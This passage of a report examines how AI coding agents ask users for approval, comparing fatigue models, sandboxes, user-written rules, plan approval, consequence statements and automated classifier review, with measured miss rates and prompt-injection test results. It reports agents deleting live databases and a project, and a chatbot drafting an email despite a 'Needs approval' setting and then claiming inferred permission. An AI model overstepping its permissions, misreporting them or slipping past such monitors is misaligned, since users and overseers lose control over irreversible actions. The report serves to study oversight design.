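The gain is much smaller than in the worked example, partly because two thirds of the actions Turan tested were dangerous. Even a perfect filter would have had to send 83 requests. A user who tires after 25 requests would have caught at most 63 per cent of the dangerous actions, so at least 37 per cent would have got through, compared with 42 per cent with Turan's imperfect filter. Dangerous actions are presumably much rarer in ordinary work, so a good filter could cut the number of requests much further.

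The order of his list also seems to matter. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly, about 52 per cent of them would get through on his curve when the agent asks about everything, not 57 per cent, so they probably came rather late in the list.

Turan warns that he assumed the curve and did not measure it. He calls the existence of a best rate below the maximum "a direct consequence of the assumed monotonically-fatiguing reviewer". He also notes that real people make mistakes even when they are fresh, so more danger would get through than his figures indicate.

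### Starting from what testers actually did

Anthropic's paid testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This suggests how much higher the refusal rate might be if an agent asked for approval less often.

A user deep into a long session might catch 5 per cent of dangerous actions, down from 17 per cent at the start. If a filter could keep that user as alert as at the start, it would do better than asking about everything as long as it passed on more than 5/17 of the dangerous actions, or about 30 per cent. This comparison is the most favourable to the filter because it sets a fresh user against a tired one. Over a whole session of 100 requests, a user who sees everything averages 11 per cent, catching 17 per cent in the first 50 requests and 5 per cent in the rest. The filter would then have to pass on about 65 per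 cent of the dangerous actions to do better.

The filter from the worked example, which passes on 90 per cent of the dangerous situations, clears both thresholds. But the user then catches only 15 per cent of them (0.90 × 0.17), and the other 85 per cent still get through. Even a perfect filter would raise the share caught only to 17 per cent, the user's rate when fresh. Cutting the requests from 100 to 30 lets the user catch an extra third of the dangerous situations under Turan's assumptions, but about one in 25 with the testers' figures.

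Asking less often helps, but it doesn't address why a fresh user misses five out of six dangerous commands. More informative requests might help with that. With the same 90 per cent filter, the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment would have caught 41 per cent of the danger when shown short descriptions and 68 per cent when shown the fullest requests. This gain is larger than any filter could produce with Anthropic's testers, although the volunteers had an easier job.

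Fuller requests also take more effort. The volunteers rated their workload at 27 with the short description and 43 with the fullest version. People might therefore tire after fewer of these requests, which strengthens the case for sending only a few.

If the user approves most of what the filter flags, it may be better to block those actions without asking, as some agents' software now tries to do. This would stop 90 per cent of the dangerous actions. In the worked example, it would also block the 21 harmless actions among the 30 flagged, which a person could have allowed.

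### A model that counts time instead of danger

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) study a related question in *When Should Users Check?*, presented in 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They consider agents that make ordinary mistakes, such as clicking the wrong date on a hotel website. Their model chooses when an agent should pause for the user to check its work so far, in order to finish the task correctly in the least time.

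They first watched eight people supervise real agents. When the result looked wrong, people usually looked through the steps from the start until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there.

The model assigns a time in seconds to each part of this routine. If each step has a probability *p* of being right, the chance that the first mistake since the last check comes at the *m*th step is *p*<sup>*m*−1</sup> × (1 − *p*). The expected time for waiting *k* steps before the next check is the time to make the check plus, for each step where the first mistake could be, its probability multiplied by the time to find it, correct it and redo the work. A program works backwards from the last step to find, for every point, the next check that takes the least expected time.

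An agent that gets each step right 91 per cent of the time completes a twelve-step task without a mistake only about a third of the time. In one of the paper's simulations, a check takes the user 10 seconds, looking at one earlier step takes 3 seconds, and redoing a step takes the agent 10 seconds. With these timings, if the agent goes wrong at step two and the user checks only at the end, the check takes 10 seconds, finding the mistake takes 6, and redoing eleven steps takes 110, for a total of 126 seconds. If the user checks after step four, the agent redoes only three steps and the total is 46 seconds. If nothing has gone wrong by then, the extra check wastes 10 seconds.

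Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. With intermediate checks, people finished in 229 seconds on average, 13.5 per cent less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks. The benefit came almost entirely from early mistakes, where the checks cut the time by about 29 per cent, while for late mistakes they added 4.5 per cent.

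In simulations, total time followed a U-shaped curve as the number of checks increased, because too few checks meant long repairs and too many meant constant interruptions. The best number of checks fell as the agent improved. In a sixteen-step task, an agent that got each step right 70 per cent of the time needed a check after almost every step, while one that was right 99 per cent of the time needed a single check at the end.

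The U-shaped curve looks like Turan's, but it has a different cause. The user in this model never tires and judges every check correctly, so the only drawback of checking is the time it takes. In the preliminary study, however, participants missed an existing mistake in five of 40 trials.

In one study, the average check took 38 per cent less time when checks were more frequent, because people had to think about only the last few steps. Up to a point, then, asking more often may make each request easier to answer. But the sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is probably too short for much fatigue to show.

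The schedule is a poor guide for irreversible actions because it measures a mistake by the time it takes to redo the work. The very reliable agent's single check, after step sixteen, comes too late if step seven deleted the live orders. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They suggest counting money and risk as well as time, and exploring mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

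### Where the argument is weak

When Turan wrote in June 2026, he knew of no measured fatigue curve for people who review agents' actions. Anthropic's figures, published two months later, are averages for two stages of a session, too few to show the curve's shape. The rising approval rates that Yu and colleagues found among code reviewers add little because they don't show how many bad changes the reviewers let in.

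The shape of the reliability curve makes a big difference. Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which simulates experts who share image-labelling work with an AI system. The simulated experts improve before they tire. In one example, reliability starts at 90 per cent, peaks at 100 per cent early in the session, and then falls along an S-shaped curve towards 70 per cent. The table applies that curve to the worked example, alongside the others.

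| Assumed user | Caught when asked about all 100 | Caught with 30 requests and a filter that passes on 90% | Share the filter must pass on to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turan's curve | 56% | 89% | 56% |
| Zhang and colleagues' example curve | 81% | 86% | 85% |
| Anthropic's testers (17% for 50 requests, then 5%) | 11% | 15% | 65% |

With the second curve, the filter's advantage shrinks from 33 points to five, and a filter that sent only 80 per cent of the dangerous actions for approval would make the agent less safe.

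Assumptions about people have a large effect in other models too. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many cases a business's AI agents should send to human reviewers to be reliable enough to use. Lowering the reviewers' assumed success rate from 90 to 80 per cent raises the average share of cases sent to them by 23 percentage points. That makes sense if reviewers never tire, but if they do, the extra cases could lower their success rate further. There is some direct evidence for choosing cases selectively. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison in which selective review caught about 15 per cent more problems than blanket oversight, at one fixed rate of false alarms.

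People may also disagree about which actions are dangerous, so a filter's 90 per cent figure depends on whose judgement is used. Turan had a language model label his 125 actions three times, as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. Agreement between the three sets of labels was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model labelled 87 actions safe as the pragmatic reviewer and 45 as the cautious one. Because a language model played all three roles, real people might agree more or less often.

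A filter built to suit one of these reviewers could fail the other. If it followed the pragmatic reviewer's labels, it would send 38 approval requests. The cautious reviewer thought 80 actions deserved a request, so the filter would send at most 48 per cent of those. Based on Turan's curve, the cautious reviewer would probably be better off seeing everything.

A filter's errors are also harder to notice than a user's. A user who approves a harmful command has at least seen the request and may remember it when something breaks, but a command that the filter lets through never produces a request. Hossain and colleagues tested their own monitoring software on 120 actions that broke the user's instructions. It caught 107, missed seven and was inconclusive on six. That catch rate is close to the 90 per cent in the worked example. When the researchers hid part of the agent's activity from the software,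 however, it caught only 64 per cent of violations that depended on several earlier steps.

Other filters make similar errors. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing systems that automatically approve coding agents' commands. Harmful outcomes followed in at least 14.8 per cent of cases on one set of tasks, and in at least 35.3 per cent on another set where the harm was hidden in the tools the commands ran. A filter that misses 35 per cent of dangerous commands passes the other 65 per cent on to a person. That is enough to be safer than asking about everything on Turan's curve, about as safe for Anthropic's testers, and well short of as safe on the curve from Zhang and colleagues.

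That comparison may make the filter look worse than it is when the harm is hidden, because a user who saw only the command would probably have approved it too. But it makes the filter look better than it is when the user has information the filter lacks. For example, a programmer who remembers that the "test" database holds real orders would refuse to let the agent empty it, if the agent asked.

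## How can an agent ask less without hiding what matters?

An agent can send fewer approval requests by asking only about actions that a filter flags as dangerous, working inside a sandbox, following rules the user wrote beforehand, or asking the user to approve a whole plan. Designers can make the remaining requests easier to answer by describing consequences instead of showing raw commands. Each method hides something from the user, and most also change who makes the decision, or when.

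| Method | Who decides | What the user no longer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Whoever set the boundary | Everything that happens inside it |
| Rules | The user, in advance | Actions that match an "allow" or "never" rule |
| Plan approval | The user, before the work starts | The separate steps |
| Consequence statements | The user, relying on a monitor's account | The raw details, unless they open them |
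| Automated review | A second AI model | Nearly every action the model allows |

### Working inside a boundary

Isolation lets an agent act freely where it can do little damage. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox, a restricted area in which Claude Code runs commands. The operating system lets these commands change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. The user gets a request only when a command tries to go beyond these limits, which also apply to any program the command starts.

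This helps when it's hard to tell from a command what it will do. In the order-search example, running `npm test` could empty the shop's live database. If that database is on another machine, the sandbox stops the connection, and the user sees a request to contact an unfamiliar address. That is a much better question than whether to run the tests, although a tired user could still click "Yes". The script hidden in `cargo build` might read the user's login key, but it couldn't send the key to an unapproved address.

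In Anthropic's own use, sandboxing cut approval requests by 84 per cent. An agent that used to ask 100 times would ask 16 times, few enough for the user in Turan's model to stay fully alert. Anthropic called the reduction safe but did not publish accident counts with and without the sandbox.

The user no longer sees what happens inside the sandbox, including any damage. The agent that deleted 90 per cent of a Cursor user's project could have done the same in a sandbox that covered the project folder. A backup protects better against that kind of accident.

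Boundaries also tend to widen over time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that every "always allow" click extends what an agent can do, and that only two of the 21 products it surveyed let users reduce those permissions. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, which the paper attributes to a sandbox that let the agent change live systems during a development task.

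Isolating an agent can also make it harder for people to monitor. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, companies' security software could not see inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

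### Rules written in advance

Claude Code lets users write rules that allow a command, block it, or require approval for it. The program applies these rules before any other check, and a rule that blocks a command works in every permission mode. A rule saves the user from answering the same question again, but it is suitable only when they can decide correctly before seeing the details.

Yan's August 2026 experiment compared approving every action with two alternatives. In a simulated day, 34 participants were asked to approve every action, while 44 supervised the same day with automated review. A model let eight of the 18 actions run and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the day's tasks. Another 35 participants first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing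 private information.

| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the tasks that were stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules were the least protected. The gap of about 20 points between them and the people who approved everything is statistically significant, but the gap between them and automated review is not after Yan corrects for multiple comparisons.

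The rules failed mostly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved two thirds of the requests for actions beyond the tasks, compared with 40 per cent among the people who were asked about every action. Of the 148 such actions that ran, participants had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

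Yan could not establish why the rule-writers approved more. Part of the difference in approval rates arises because the people most opposed to an action could choose "never" and would not be asked about it. But the 39.6 per cent in the table includes the actions that "never" rules stopped, so this doesn't explain why the group did worse overall. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already taken care of safety. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

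Choosing "ask" for deletions wasn't unreasonable, because a rule against deleting anything would also stop deletions the user wanted. But no task needed access to private information, so "never" would have blocked every unwanted action in that category without interfering with any task. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" there, though they couldn't have known when they wrote the rule that no task would need access.

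The experiment has weaknesses. Yan initially assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited more people for the rules group alone. The categories were also broad, and a narrower rule such as "never delete anything in the orders folder" might have worked better.

In the automated review, the model cut the requests almost by half and still showed participants every action that went beyond the tasks, yet they stopped slightly fewer of those actions than people who saw all 18 requests. With so few requests there was probably little fatigue to relieve, so asking less could still make people more careful in long sessions. But the result suggests that good filtering alone won't make a rested user more attentive.

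Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions a rule would cover before they choose it. After repeated approvals, software could also propose a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to one colleague. That would save effort, but Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approvals may not reflect a real preference.

### Approving a plan

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan without editing the project's code. The user can edit the plan, send it back with comments or approve it. Anthropic's documentation describes two main ways to approve it, which are to let the agent carry out the plan in auto mode or to review each edit. Reviewing each edit brings back many of the approval requests.

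With a plan, the user makes one decision about the purpose of the work while already thinking about it. Users reject plans far more often than single requests, though this may reflect their preferences as much as careful review. The evidence for settling questions early is better. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites an experiment in which letting agents ask about vague instructions improved their success on programming tasks by up to 74 per cent. The experiment did not measure whether anyone prevented an accident.

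After approving a plan, the user stops seeing how the agent carries it out. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice scenario, a sensible plan would have been to add up the invoices and send the auditor the totals. The user would have approved it, but the plan couldn't have included a warning about the hidden instruction in the supplier's document, because the agent wouldn't have found it yet.

Important steps are also hard to find in a long plan. If step 14 of 20 is "remove unused databases", the user could miss it, just as a shareholder could miss the new lawsuit on page 43. A planner could put irreversible steps at the top and name what they affect.

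### Stating consequences instead of commands

An ordinary approval request to delete a database might show only `dropdb orders_old`. A consequence statement could read: "This permanently deletes 48,000 orders. The newest is four minutes old, and there is no backup." The user doesn't have to know what `dropdb` does, and the age of the newest order suggests that the database is still in use.

Hossain and colleagues tested a more elaborate version in a November 2026 study. Their interface quotes the user's original instruction and shows the exact action and its recipient. Above the buttons, it shows the combined effect of the agent's steps, which in this case was that an attachment made from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. The user can open the records behind that statement. The interface does not label the action as a violation, so the user still has to compare it with the instruction.

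The monitoring software prepares the statement from its own record of what the agent did, not from the agent's description. It tracks where each file came from. If the agent builds `report.csv` from a file of raw invoices, the software treats the report as containing raw invoice data, even if the agent copied only the totals. This cautious assumption will sometimes cause a false alarm. If part of the record is missing, the software reports the missing information as unknown.

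After the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks, volunteers approved 7.9 points fewer unsafe actions with this interface than with a plain log of the same facts, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 unsafe actions with either version.

The researchers also let the software block actions without asking a person. In tests on two small language models, each facing 120 attacks, unauthorised actions went ahead in 110 of the 240 runs without blocking and in 13 with it. The agents finished 206 of 240 legitimate tasks with blocking, compared with 214 without it. When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's own instruction, the software caught 30 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, instead of 69, and false alarms tripled.

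The user has to trust whoever wrote a statement like this. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could make people less careful, and they call for a study that deliberately shows people wrong summaries. Until someone runs that study, it is unclear how much the link to the underlying records protects users, since few people may open it.

### Review by a second model

Claude Code's auto mode removes most approval requests by having its classifier check the agent's actions. Each action goes through these steps:

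1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, except for those so broad that they would let almost any program run.
2. Reading files and editing the project usually go ahead without review.
3. The classifier checks nearly everything else. It blocks actions that are irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the user's own environment, unless the user has clearly asked for them. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, stay blocked even then.
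4. After a block, the agent receives a reason and either finds a safer way or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic designed it this way so that neither the agent nor a malicious document could persuade it to approve something. A separate check scans outside content for hidden instructions.

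The classifier also has to work out what the user agreed to. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete a batch of them from the shared server. The classifier should block that, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

In March, Anthropic tested a quick yes-or-no check that tends to block when in doubt, then added a slower check that reconsiders whatever the quick one blocked.

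| What Anthropic measured | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 from employees' work | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real unauthorised actions allowed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data allowed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95 per cent of the needless blocks, but it lets through nearly three times as many unauthorised actions. A needless block does less harm here than a needless approval request, because the agent usually tries another way without interrupting anyone. This is a reason to tolerate more needless blocks than the final system does, at least for serious actions.

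Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It treated an instruction such as "Clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a much more drastic step. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has since tested the classifier by planting invented attacks in real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the user's project, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret, so the improvement wasn't just memorisation. Anthropic cautions that the miss rate on ordinary work will differ.

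### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how serious the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Level 7 harm was something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other level Anthropic tested.

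These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode produced 100 seriously harmful sessions, all of them flagged. If the systems flagged 1,587 manual sessions in total, the harmful share would be 6.3 per cent. If they flagged 4,167 auto mode sessions, perhaps because those sessions were longer and triggered more checks, the share would be 2.4 per cent, even though both modes produced the same number of seriously harmful sessions. Anthropic did not publish the number of flagged sessions or the total number of sessions in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

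Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If they follow that advice, more of the manual sessions will involve systems where level 7 harm is possible.

Another problem is that a model did the grading. It had to judge whether the user had asked for the action, which is the judgement the classifier most often got wrong. If the grader makes the same mistake, it will count some of the harm the classifier let through as requested, and auto mode will look safer than it is. People could check a sample of the grades, but Anthropic's account doesn't mention such a check.

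The comparison therefore gives some reason to think auto mode is no worse than typical manual approval, which fits the experiment with paid testers. It is only weak evidence that auto mode cuts serious accidents by more than half.

### Current defaults and other developers

Auto mode has spread since August. Anthropic's current documentation lists it as the starting mode for Claude Code in a terminal or VS Code on every plan, including Enterprise and API accounts. Organisations configured for US health privacy law still start in Manual mode, and administrators can turn auto mode off. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

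The documentation warns against using auto mode in place of review on sensitive operations. Users can follow that advice without going back to approving everything by writing a rule that forces an approval request for particular commands, even in auto mode.

Anthropic also changes what the classifier blocks. In March, its default rules stopped the agent from pushing changes straight to a project's main branch, the version everyone shares, but the agent may now do so by default. Most users probably never compare the old and new rules, so the company can change the threshold without their noticing.

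OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. When Michael and Roesner tried it in May and June 2026, it was off by default, and users could turn it on only for all of a session's tools at once. The only direct comparison is a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Each scenario hid malicious instructions in content that the agent read. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

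That result mostly reflects the underlying models. With no reviewer, attacks succeeded 0.09 per cent of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop, compared with 19.03 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped about 70 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which is better evidence of the value of automated review than Anthropic's perfect score. The test left out both companies' own browser protections, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

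Michael and Roesner also found that a setting can give users less control than it appears to. They set an email tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", and the chatbot created a draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their message. A user who has chosen that setting will reasonably assume that if the chatbot hasn't asked, it hasn't done anything.

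### Burden and protection

Michael and Roesner checked 21 proposed permission systems for three qualities: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. None had all three. The five commercial agents they tried mostly offered either frequent requests or automated review that users could barely inspect or adjust. These agents did better at letting people change their minds, which only six of the 21 proposals clearly allowed.

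*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reaches a similar conclusion from 59 papers and 21 products. It rates per-action approval as strong protection with a heavy burden, and boundaries as moderate in both protection and burden. Rules in a formal language protect well but few users can write them, while rules in ordinary English are easy to write but often work only if the agent's own model follows them.

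The researchers based these ratings on judgement, not measurement. The strong rating for per-action approval assumes that people read the requests, but Anthropic's testers mostly missed the dangerous one. The survey reported in April that no product relied on an AI model alone to decide whether actions were safe. Auto mode now comes close to that for many actions, though users' rules still apply and it can still return to manual approval.

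The survey's strongest argument for keeping people involved is that some decisions depend on facts only the user knows. This still holds, since a more capable model can't supply a fact that nobody has given it. This suggests using requests to collect such facts. Hossain and colleagues propose something similar. When their monitor lacks evidence, it would send the case to the user and explain what is missing, instead of blocking the action silently.

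### Checking what the agent left out

When an agent filters its requests, the user can't question the ones it never makes. A materiality overlay would have the same drawback for shareholders, who couldn't tell whether a company left out a trivial fact or misjudged an important one. Agents have an advantage over companies here, because software can record every action, including those the agent never asked about.

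Claude Code already keeps a list of recently blocked actions, and the user can approve one so that the agent may try it again. This helps people find false alarms, but misses are harder to find because actions the classifier wrongly allowed don't appear on the list.

A full log would include them, along with thousands of file reads and test runs. This is Marshall's "avalanche of trivial information", except that nobody has to read it before work can continue. Logs help people reconstruct an accident they already know about, but they are much less good at revealing one. Anthropic points out that if hidden instructions have misled an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised action.

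A short summary at the end of each session would be easier to read. For the order-search task, the user might learn that the agent read a settings file containing a password, installed one package and pushed three changes to the shared branch. The user could then remove the package or reverse the changes. Software should build the summary from the recorded actions, as Hossain and colleagues' monitor does, because an agent that misunderstood what it did would describe it wrongly. A summary comes too late for anything that can't be undone, so the agent still has to ask before deleting a database. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

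Summaries also leave things out, and somebody has to check them. Random sampling doesn't rely on the filter to pick out what matters, but it takes a lot of reading. If one in 1,000 of the actions that the classifier checks is dangerous, and it misses 17 per cent of those, as in the March test, a person would have to read about 5,850 allowed actions, on average, to find a dangerous one.

The March figures suggest that a better place to look is among the actions that the quick check blocked and the slower check then let through. The quick check missed 6.6 per cent of the unauthorised actions and the two checks together missed 17 per cent, so this group contained about three fifths of the misses. It contained only about 8 per cent of the harmless actions. Reviewers who sampled only from this group would find one dangerous action in about 780.

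Reading 780 actions at 20 seconds each takes more than four hours, which is too long for one user but only about five minutes per person for a team of 50. The estimate rests on just 52 unauthorised actions, and a sample from this group would never reveal the dangers that the quick check missed. The people reading the samples could also get tired, but mixing in a few known dangerous commands would show whether they were still paying attention.
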